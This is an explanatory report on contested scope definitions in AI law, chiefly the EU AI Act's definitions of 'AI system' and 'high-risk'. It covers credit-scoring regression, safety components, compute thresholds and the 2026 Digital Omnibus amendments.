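# Contested Legal Definitions That Decide Which Rules an AI System Falls Under

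## How a legal definition decides which AI rules apply

A scope definition is the part of a law that sets which systems, models, companies or uses the law's duties apply to. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such definitions because the term covers software as different as spam filters, programs that score loan applicants and large language models, and few lawmakers want one set of rules for all of it. A company has all of a law's duties if its software fits the definition and none if it doesn't, regardless of how much harm the software does. Much of the argument over AI regulation has therefore been about words such as "high-risk", "general-purpose", "frontier developer" and "product".

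The most elaborate set of these definitions is in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended parts of it. In the United States, the contested definitions are mostly in state and city laws and in the liability rules that courts apply.

### One chatbot, several categories

When a software company sells other businesses a chatbot that runs on a language model it trained itself, the first question in the EU is whether the chatbot counts as an "AI system". The current definition, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 3*, covers a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The chatbot easily fits. The company is then the provider, defined as whoever develops a system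 or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A business that uses the chatbot in its work is a deployer.

Because this system talks to people, its provider has had a duty since 2 August 2026 to design it so that they know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives four conditions for this duty: the software is an AI system, it holds a genuine two-way exchange, it communicates directly, without a human go-between, and the other party is a natural person. The duty would not arise if the company used the same model in the background to sort support tickets.

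Now suppose the sales team adds a web page offering the chatbot as a way to screen job applicants. Because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the page can make the chatbot a high-risk AI system even though its code hasn't changed. From 2 December 2027, high-risk systems will be subject to duties on risk assessment, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. If a customer, rather than the company, turned the chatbot into a recruitment tool, the customer would take over the provider's duties. The company would then have to hand over documentation and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

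The underlying language model is classified separately. Under the EU AI Act it is probably a general-purpose AI model, so its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk", which adds duties on evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The comparable threshold in California and New York is 10^26. If a user is harmed and sues in an American court, the case may depend on whether the chatbot is a product or a service.

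The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI "nudification" apps. High-risk systems are legal but must meet heavy obligations. A third group, which includes chatbots and deepfake generators, must meet disclosure requirements. The Act adds no new rules for the remaining systems, which the Commission says are the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU. General-purpose models fall under separate rules based on what a model can do rather than how it is used.

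### Enforcers and penalties

The wording of the law also decides who enforces the chatbot's duties. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It therefore supervises the company in the example, while a national market surveillance authority would normally supervise a start-up selling an identical hiring chatbot on a model licensed from someone else. The Commission also enforces the rules on the models themselves. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

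The penalty rules, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Chapter XII*, set three bands of fines. A banned practice can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches of most other duties can cost up to €15 million or 3%, and giving authorities false or misleading information up to €7.5 million or 1%. A provider that doesn't disclose that its chatbot is a machine therefore faces the same maximum fine as a provider of a high-risk system that skips its risk assessment. The high-risk label changes how much work a provider must do to avoid a fine. The definition of a small or medium-sized firm also matters, because the cap for these firms is the lower of the two figures. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000 in the middle band.

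### Who settles what the words mean

The company usually applies a definition first, by classifying its own system, and is responsible for the result if an authority disagrees. The legislature can change the definition itself, as the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, did in 2026 when they rewrote the Act's definition of a "safety component". They have also delegated some of this power to the Commission, which may add uses to the high-risk list or change the compute threshold. Such a change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either of them can extend by three more.

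The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and the Commission writes in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission was still calling them a draft in September 2026. Companies still read such documents closely. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models are not binding either, but the Commission states in its explanation of them that it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that follows a different interpretation takes the risk that the Court will disagree. The Court may cancel, reduce or increase a fine from the Commission.

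The ranking is similar in the United States. Statutes come first, and formal rules that an agency adopts under statutory authority also bind, but informal guidance does not. Courts have the last word on meaning. An imprecise definition can also put the law containing it at legal risk. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, cites the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning, and the EU principle of legal certainty, which entitles people to know their obligations.

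### The kinds of test

Lawmakers have tried several ways to define which AI systems a rule covers. Each is easy to check in one respect but leaves an easy way to avoid the rule.

One approach is to define software by the technique used to build it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as Schuett quotes it in a later version of the same paper, covered software developed with methods on an annexed list. An engineer can check from the code whether software meets this definition. But a developer can avoid the definition by using a method that isn't on the list, and as new methods appear, software will fall outside it without anyone intending that.

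Another test is intended purpose, which caught the chatbot with the recruitment page. In the AI Act it means the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Outsiders can check much of this by reading the sales materials. A provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding the sensitive use in its terms of service, which the Commission's draft guidelines try to prevent. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer alone would not help where the rest of the marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees this as a presumption against broadly marketed tools, many of whose makers openly advertise uses in recruitment and legal research. A customer's use against the provider's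 instructions falls under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is by definition outside the intended purpose.

Several tests are numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure. For AI models, the usual measure is training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers stored as digits and an exponent, and the legal figure is the total over training, not the number per second. A developer can calculate this total before training starts. For example, if 10,000 chips each sustain 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second and reach 10^25 in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

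According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on compute figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of verifying them. A developer might also stay under a threshold through distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) or by spreading a training run across reporting boundaries. Even without evasion, a compute threshold can miss models that need oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds designed around pretraining, the first long phase of training, would not have captured the early reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to later reinforcement learning. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow every year at an accelerating rate. A fixed threshold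 can therefore also cover models that no longer need oversight.

Money is the other common measure. A law can base its threshold on what a developer spent on training, which an auditor can check against invoices. But the price of computation falls, so an equally capable model may cost less than the threshold a year later, and a company that owns its data centres has some freedom in what it charges itself. A law can instead use annual revenue, which companies already report for other reasons. California and New York reserve their heaviest frontier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A laboratory with rich investors and few customers falls below such a threshold. Both states count affiliates' revenue; otherwise, a group could avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

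Laws on decisions about people often depend on how much the software influences the outcome. The AI Act, as quoted in Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), makes an exception for systems on its sensitive list that do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. It is easy to check whether a tool produces a score and whether a person signs the final decision, but much harder to see whether that person ever departs from the score. An employer's easiest way to avoid the rules is therefore to have a manager routinely approve the tool's results. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that human involvement alone does not remove high-risk status, since it does not change the system's purpose.

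The last test is legal nature, meaning whether something is a product or a service. A toaster is clearly a product, but software is harder to classify. Its maker can strengthen the argument that it is a service by renting out online access instead of giving customers a copy.

Whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service affects what an injured person has to prove. Strict liability generally applies only to products, and it requires showing that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful the maker was. If a court rules that the chatbot is a service, the person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That usually requires finding out what the company's engineers knew and did. The difference is smaller for design defects, because many American courts ask whether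 a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

### Too wide and too narrow

Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating for the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Most definitions are both.

Suppose a hypothetical market has 100 hiring tools, of which 10 wrongly reject qualified people, and complying with a new law costs €200,000 per tool. If the law covers makers with revenue above €50 million, it applies to 20 tools, 6 of them faulty, and misses the other 4 faulty tools. Lowering the threshold to €10 million extends the law to 50 tools, 9 of them faulty. It then misses only 1 faulty tool, but the number of sound tools it burdens rises from 14 to 41. The total compliance cost rises from €4 million to €10 million, or €2 million for each additional faulty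 tool covered. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many qualified applicants each faulty tool rejects.

Lawmakers could also base the test on whether a tool rejects people without anyone reading the application. Suppose 15 of the tools do this and 9 of those are faulty. A law covering these 15 would miss 1 faulty tool, the same as the lower revenue threshold, but would burden only 6 sound ones. This test is far better on paper, but it is harder to apply. Revenue is in the annual accounts, whereas an inspector would have to examine how each customer hires to find out who reads the applications.

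The maker of one of the sound tools will want a narrow definition and, above all, one it can apply before it spends money on development. A firm that already pays for compliance, though, may welcome a definition that also covers smaller rivals. The regulator has limited staff and needs a line it can check from documents and defend in court, so the revenue figure will look attractive even though it is a crude guide to which tools are faulty. An applicant rejected by one of the 4 missed tools encounters the definition only after the rejection. The maker's turnover, its training compute and the wording of its brochure made no difference to how the tool treated her, so she would want the definition to depend on the harm itself, which a company cannot measure before launch. If the new law doesn't cover her, she must rely on older law, often through a negligence claim against a company whose records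 she has never seen.

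## What counts as an "AI system" in the EU AI Act

A chatbot that runs on a large language model easily meets the definition of an "AI system" in Article 3(1) of the AI Act. The disputes have been about older and simpler software, especially the statistical formulas that banks and insurers use to score customers.

### Drafting history

The Commission's first definition, in its April 2021 proposal, set two conditions. The software had to be able to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for "human-defined objectives", a phrase that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, had used in its 2019 definition. It also had to be developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a post on the blog Minimize Regret, reprints the list: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches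 such as expert systems, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The last entry could cover a route planner, which searches, or a spreadsheet that fits a trend line.

Ireland objected in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes. In a similar Council paper, another delegation worried instead that the word "software" might exclude AI built purely in hardware. According to the review of academic criticism in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026), some scholars thought the definition too broad, while others doubted that the EU could update the list fast enough.

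In December 2022 the Council dropped the annex. Its new definition, quoted in WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), required "elements of autonomy" and inference through "machine learning and/or logic and knowledge based approaches". Statistics was no longer a separate category. Member states wanted to exclude traditional software, according to a Euractiv report in ETCentric's *European Council Weighs in on the Artificial Intelligence Act*. But banks gained less from this than they might have hoped. Poretschkin notes that a recital (an explanatory paragraph in a law's preamble) in a Council compromise draft named logistic regression, the standard method of credit scoring, as a machine learning technique.

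The final Act follows the OECD, whose definitions name no techniques, as the European Parliament preferred. Under the definition the OECD adopted in November 2023, an AI system is a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A separate sentence adds that systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The EU's drafters kept almost all of this but moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence, where they look like conditions. They put the techniques in recital 12, which guides interpretation but is not part of the definition.

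### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements:

1. The system must be "machine-based". The Commission would count even biological systems if they compute, so all software passes.
2. It must operate "with varying levels of autonomy". Only systems that people run entirely by hand fail this. A program into which a clerk types every input still passes if it works out the result itself.
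3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may go on learning in use. Because of the word "may", a model that never changes after release can still be an AI system.
4. It has "explicit or implicit objectives". An explicit objective might be an error measure that the developer tells the program to minimise. These objectives are internal to the system and differ from its intended purpose.
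5. It "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.
6. The outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which covers a robot arm as well as a flow of data.

A program that automatically refuses a loan to anyone under 21 meets every element of the definition except the fifth, inference. It runs on a machine, acts without a clerk, has an objective and produces a decision with consequences. It falls outside the Act because a person wrote the rule, and recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom Poretschkin cites, concluded that only inference separates AI from conventional software.

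Engineers normally use "inference" for running a finished model on a new case. Under recital 12 of the Act, it also includes the ability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mostly happens while developers are building the system. The test therefore depends largely on where the rule that turns inputs into outputs came from. A system can qualify if that rule came at least partly from data, or if the program reasons over knowledge that experts have encoded. The Act does not specify how much of the rule has to come from data, which is the issue in the argument over credit scoring.

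### What the Commission leaves outside

The European Commission approved its guidelines as a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the guidelines were late because Commission departments disagreed over whether logistic regression should be in scope. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, says in *Artificial intelligence getting AI Act ready business* that it and other financial groups "successfully contributed to shifting" the Commission towards a narrower reading. A lobby group has reason to overstate its influence, but the internal dispute makes the claim plausible.

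The Commission's guidelines exclude four groups of software, including basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction systems. Basic data processing, such as database filters, spreadsheets and sales dashboards, is excluded because it follows fixed instructions without any "learning, reasoning or modelling". The example given of classical heuristics is a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a preset formula. Simple prediction systems include a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. The Commission concedes that these systems may technically count as machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical rule could match their performance.

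The remaining group is "systems for improving mathematical optimization". The Commission's examples are machine learning models that speed up physics simulations or help a satellite operator allocate bandwidth. Their adjustments improve computing performance without changing how the system makes decisions. The Commission also mentions linear and logistic regression, which it says "have the capacity to infer" but do not go beyond basic data processing. A system's use "in consolidated manner for many years" may indicate that it does not go beyond such processing.

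The reasoning has several flaws. Poretschkin points out that, under recital 12, the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing, so a model that can infer can hardly be doing only basic data processing. Regression also learns from data, which the Commission's own description of basic data processing rules out. And the age of a method is a poor guide to what it does.

It is no clearer which rule-based software counts as AI. The Commission lists searching and sorting among the operations with which a knowledge-based AI system can "reason", yet it excludes the chess program and the database. It also gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) classifies the expert systems that health insurers use as fixed sets of rules, not AI.

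### One credit score, calculated several ways

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the probability that an applicant will not repay a loan. With logistic regression, its analysts choose the inputs, say the number of late payments (L) and monthly income in thousands of euros (M), and fix the form of the formula:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁L + w₂M

A computer then finds the values of b, w₁ and w₂ that best fit the bank's past loans. Say they are −3, 0.8 and −0.2. An applicant with two late payments and an income of €3,000 has z = −2 and a default probability of about 12%. With no late payments, z would be −3.6 and the probability about 2.7%. If the bank refuses anyone above 10%, it refuses this applicant because of the late payments. The bank can show their exact effect, since each one multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2, whatever the income.

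A neural network would pass the same inputs through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. The last unit typically uses the same formula as logistic regression, but applies it to quantities that the earlier layers have learned to compute. With ten inputs, logistic regression has 11 numbers to fit, while a small network with two layers of 64 units has 4,929. In the network, a late payment may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, and its effect can't be read from any single number.

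The neural network is an AI system because the Commission describes such networks as a form of machine learning and none of its exclusions applies. The Act's high-risk list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the provider will normally have to meet all the high-risk duties once they take effect.

Whether a regression model is an AI system depends on how one reads a badly written sentence in the Commission's guidelines. It excludes systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Financial firms take this to exclude regression itself. Grammatically, though, regression is an example of the methods that the excluded systems speed up. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the campaign group Irish Council for Civil Liberties, therefore argues that regression is exempt only when it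 serves optimisation, so a regression model that decides who gets a loan or a benefit would be in scope. The Commission's distinction between improving computation and adjusting "decision making models" supports this reading. But its remark that "those models" do not go beyond basic data processing fits the firms' reading better, and neither side can point to a ruling.

Poretschkin tries to clarify the question by grading systems from level 0, where people specify everything, to level 4, where the data also determine the model's features. Ordinary logistic regression is at level 1. If the Commission meant to exclude it, the threshold for an AI system is above level 1, and systems from level 3 upwards clearly match recital 12. If fitting the weights already counts as deriving a model from data, the threshold is at level 1.

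Real scorecards complicate this, because lenders usually sort each input into bands before they run the regression. Poretschkin built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one, analysts drew the bands and picked the inputs by hand. For the other, a decision-tree algorithm drew the bands and an automated procedure picked the inputs. The automated version reaches level 3 because, under Poretschkin's rule, the most data-driven component sets the level for the whole system.

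| Version of the score | What people fix | What the data fix | Poretschkin's level | Status under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table written by hand | Everything | Nothing | 0 | Outside |
| Regression with hand-drawn bands | Inputs, bands, form of the formula | Weights | 1 | Disputed |
| Regression with automated bands | Candidate inputs, limits on the bands, form of the formula | Weights, bands, choice of inputs | 3 | Probably inside |
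| Neural network | Inputs, size of the network | Weights, internal features | 4 | Inside |

The two regression scorecards were almost equally accurate. The chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.8502 for the manual version and 0.8517 for the automated one. A lender that wants to stay out of the Act could therefore have an analyst draw the bands and lose almost no accuracy.

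### Attempts to settle the question

In March 2026 the European Central Bank (2026) asked legislators to exclude regression models used for credit scoring from the high-risk category, unless they are part of more complex AI systems. A month later the German Banking Industry Committee, writing on behalf of about 2,500 banks and insurers, reported signs that the AI Office might be reconsidering its interpretation and could extend the definition to common statistical methods. The committee's members had made investment and compliance decisions based on the February 2025 guidelines.

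The Digital Omnibus did not settle what counts as an AI system. The adopted text changed other definitions but not this one, so Article 3(1) still has its 2024 wording in December 2026.

The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (June 2026) makes the most detailed case that the existing wording already excludes regression. The association argues that regression models do not meet the definition's elements of autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. The first two arguments are weak, because adaptiveness is optional and a pricing model that calculates premiums unattended has all the autonomy the Commission requires. On inference, the association says that experts fix the equation in advance and can trace every result. Experts do fix the equation's form, but its weights still come from data.

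### Should simple scoring systems be exempt?

Excluding software by technique ignores its effect on people. If a credit officer wrote a scorecard from experience with exactly the same points as one of Poretschkin's regression scorecards, every applicant would get the same score and the same decision. Yet the officer's version would be outside the Act however the dispute over regression ends. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) reports one scholar's view that the Act should also cover complex rule-based systems because they can be as opaque as other AI. A legislature can also avoid the problem by regulating the software's part in a decision, as Colorado did in 2026 when it dropped the term AI from its law.

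The usual reply, which Ireland made in 2021, is that a wide definition would regulate ordinary software. This was a stronger argument against the annex than it is against counting regression today. The Act adds almost no duties for systems outside its risk categories, so a shop that used regression to forecast sales would take on little more than a mild duty to support its staff's AI literacy. Counting regression would mainly affect sensitive uses such as lending, where opponents have better arguments. The European Central Bank considers regression easy to explain and already subject to extensive banking supervision. The actuaries add that if transparent and opaque models carried the same duties, firms would have less reason to choose the transparent ones.

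That incentive has some value, but a rejected applicant may never see the formula that a bank's analysts can read, and even a readable formula can give weight to a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin. Banking supervision also cannot simply replace the AI Act. The European Central Bank acknowledges in the same opinion that banking supervisors have a different mandate and generally will not, or cannot, pursue breaches of the Act.

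## What counts as "high-risk" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heavy duties apply only to AI systems that Article 6 classes as high-risk. A system can qualify either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its provider intends it for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. A provider whose system has a listed use can take it out of the category if one of four exceptions applies. The provider itself judges whether one does, and this has been the most disputed part of the article.

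### Regulated products and their safety components

The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU safety laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars, aircraft and other goods. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. The system is itself a product under one of these laws, or its provider intends it to be a safety component of such a product.
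2. The law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale.

The third party is usually a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated. The classification is the same whether the AI is built into the product or supplied later as a software update or remote service.

EU law generally lets makers of simple, low-risk products do their own assessments, so the second condition excludes those products. Some laws give makers a choice of procedure. A toy maker, for instance, can skip an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has recognised as a way of meeting its rules. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission still counts such toys as meeting the condition. Otherwise a manufacturer could change its product's risk class by choosing a different procedure.

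A component meets the definition of a safety component if it passes either of two tests. The first is whether it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera that stops a robot arm when someone walks into its cell passes this test. The second is whether its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. The Commission's example is AI that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that learns a family's routine and sets the heating schedule is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill.

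The failure test is harder to avoid than the function test because a provider has a lot of control over its stated purpose but much less over what happens when a system breaks. The Commission would still require a realistic danger in the product concerned. Financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience do not count, but psychological trauma that leaves someone unable to carry out ordinary tasks does.

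### The listed uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only particular uses within each area are high-risk. Because this route looks at intended use, a language model is not high-risk in itself, which is what OpenAI had argued to EU officials. A small change in use can move a system across the line, as some of the European Commission's draft examples show:

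| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Finding a fugitive on CCTV by comparing people's gait with a stored profile | Following a person on CCTV by a red scarf |
| Border gates | Comparing a traveller's face with the passport chip and with a criminal database | Comparing the face with the passport chip only |
| Credit | Scoring a person who applies for a loan | Scoring a company from its balance sheet, even if the owner backs the loan |
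| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence for the police | Detecting money laundering for an accounting firm that is meeting its own legal duty |

Whether the software in the money-laundering example is high-risk depends on who it is used for. If the police gave one of their listed tasks to a private firm, the firm would be acting on their behalf and its system would be high-risk.

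The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can add or remove uses and change the four exceptions. It must review the list every year and published its first review on 22 May 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

### The four exceptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of these conditions, which the European Commission illustrates in its draft:

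1. It performs a narrow procedural task. A program may sort school applications by the grade applied for, or spot duplicate files. It may not label documents as more or less useful, or score them.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished. It may flag contradictions in a written decision, but not replace the decision with a substantially different one.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. The Act's own example is software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. A person must have completed the assessment first, and the software must not replace or influence it without proper human review.
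4. It does preparatory work for an assessment. It may show a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions, but a recommendation on the particular claim goes too far.

A system is exempt if it meets one of the four conditions, and its provider does not have to show separately that it is safe. The Commission acknowledges that some risk may remain in exempt systems. A system that meets none of the conditions is high-risk even if it is harmless. The Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

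None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act defines profiling as EU data protection law does, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or finances. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may not involve any judgement or prediction about them.

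This rule excludes most hiring tools that the exceptions might otherwise have covered. Suppose a company sells a tool that copies details from CVs into a table and removes duplicates. That is probably a narrow procedural task. If the company adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each applicant suits the job, the tool makes a value judgement about the applications, so the task is no longer merely procedural. The tool also predicts how people will perform, which is profiling, so none of the other exceptions can apply either.

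The company might try to sell the table-maker as an exempt system and the scorer as a separate, high-risk one. The Commission would treat the two as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The table-maker would stay exempt only if it were separate in practice and did not feed the scorer. The Commission takes the same view of groups of AI agents that pass work to one another.

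Profiling the company's own staff has the same effect. In one of the Commission's examples, a system checks whether recruiters depart from their employer's usual hiring pattern. This could fall under the third exception, but the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A provider that relies on an exception must document the system's intended purpose, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must do this before the system goes on the market, and it must also register the system in an EU database. No authority has to approve the document, but a market surveillance authority can ask for it later, reassess the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to get round those rules, it can also fine the provider.

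### Where the exceptions came from

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every system for a listed use would have been high-risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents national governments, proposed to exempt a system whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision, provided it was unlikely to cause a significant risk. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to object.

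Industry groups supported such a filter, arguing that a list of uses alone would catch harmless office tools. In a joint statement in September 2023, more than a hundred civil society organisations called the filter a loophole and asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's text. They objected mainly that companies would be classifying their own products despite having a financial interest in the result.

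The following month, negotiators were working on a version with a fixed list of conditions. Euractiv reported that the Parliament's own legal service objected to it. The legal service thought that letting developers decide whether their systems were high-risk conflicted with the Act's aim of addressing the risks of such systems and would create legal uncertainty. The final Act kept the provider's self-assessment, the profiling rule and the duty to register.

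Without any exceptions, software that a school used to sort applications by grade would have counted as high-risk, even though the task is clerical. The Parliament's 2023 version would also have solved this problem, while giving an authority notice of each exemption and a deadline for objecting. But reading the notifications would have added to national authorities' workload. Under the adopted version, authorities can choose which cases to examine, and most exemptions may never be checked.

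### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, as Marcelin (2026) recounts in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

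The delay also reduces the number of systems that the rules will ever cover. Under the amended Article 111(2), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but it is now exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

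Parliament and the Council also rewrote the rules on safety components. In recital 7 of the Omnibus they say that the old definition was unclear and risked extending the high-risk category too far. They added the sentence that ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose, and three new paragraphs in Article 6:

- Under Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
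- Under Article 6(1b), AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component even so.
- Under Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not count towards the second condition if the law requires it solely for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

Article 6(1b) removes much of the exemption that Article 6(1a) creates. For example, AI that only optimises combustion in a gas appliance seems to be exempt under 6(1a), but 6(1b) brings it back into scope because its failure could poison someone. The software that remains exempt mostly neither protects anyone nor endangers anyone when it fails, and it was not a safety component under the old definition either. The Commission's draft guidelines, which quote the old definition, already exclude almost the same functions.

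The new text may change the outcome when a failure would damage only property. The definition still covers components whose failure endangers property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Read literally, the new text exempts AI that only optimises an industrial boiler's output and whose failure could wreck the boiler but not hurt anyone. A court might avoid this result by treating a danger to property as a safety-related aspect, which would make Article 6(1a) inapplicable.

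Machinery lost more of its coverage when the Omnibus moved it from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, which used to be mainly vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft, and lawmakers are supposed to write equivalent requirements into the law for each sector. A camera that stops a robot arm can therefore still be high-risk, but its maker has to look to machinery law for its duties. Lawmakers say only, in recital 27, that the sector laws will take over the requirements "in due course".

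Products that stayed in Section A may also face fewer duties under the AI Act. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit those duties, which it may do only where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The affected systems would still be classed as high-risk.

### The duty to register exempted systems

The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal would have abolished the registration of systems that providers exempt under Article 6(3). Providers would still have had to document their reasoning, but only authorities could have asked to see it. Parliament and the Council kept registration, which they describe in recital 22 as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

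Lawmakers shortened the registration form by deleting two entries, the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it is available. The provider still has to give its name, the system's trade name, its intended purpose and status, and the exception it relies on. A journalist or a trade union could therefore find out that the maker of a hiring tool claims the tool does only preparatory work. To learn why, they would have to persuade an authority to request the provider's documentation, or the provider to publish it.

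This weakens one of the main checks on self-assessment. Competitors and rejected applicants are more likely than an overstretched authority to notice that a tool does more than its maker admits, and a written justification would have given them something to test. Anyone can still compare the tool's stated purpose with its maker's advertising.

### What each side asked for and what it got

Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a law firm briefing, attributes the amendments to sustained industry pressure and to doubts that the EU could issue its guidance in time. The two causes are hard to separate, because companies wanted a delay and the EU's failure to produce standards on time gave them a good argument for one.

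| Who | What they wanted | What the Omnibus contains |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | A delay tied to the availability of standards, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028; no registration of exempted systems | The final dates as fixed dates; registration with a shorter form |
| European Central Bank | Credit scoring by simple regression taken out of the high-risk category | The delay, but no change to Annex III |
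| Technology trade groups | Deeper simplification | The delay, the machinery change and the safety-component paragraphs |
| Consumer groups | No weakening of protections | Registration kept, but later dates and lighter duties for some products |

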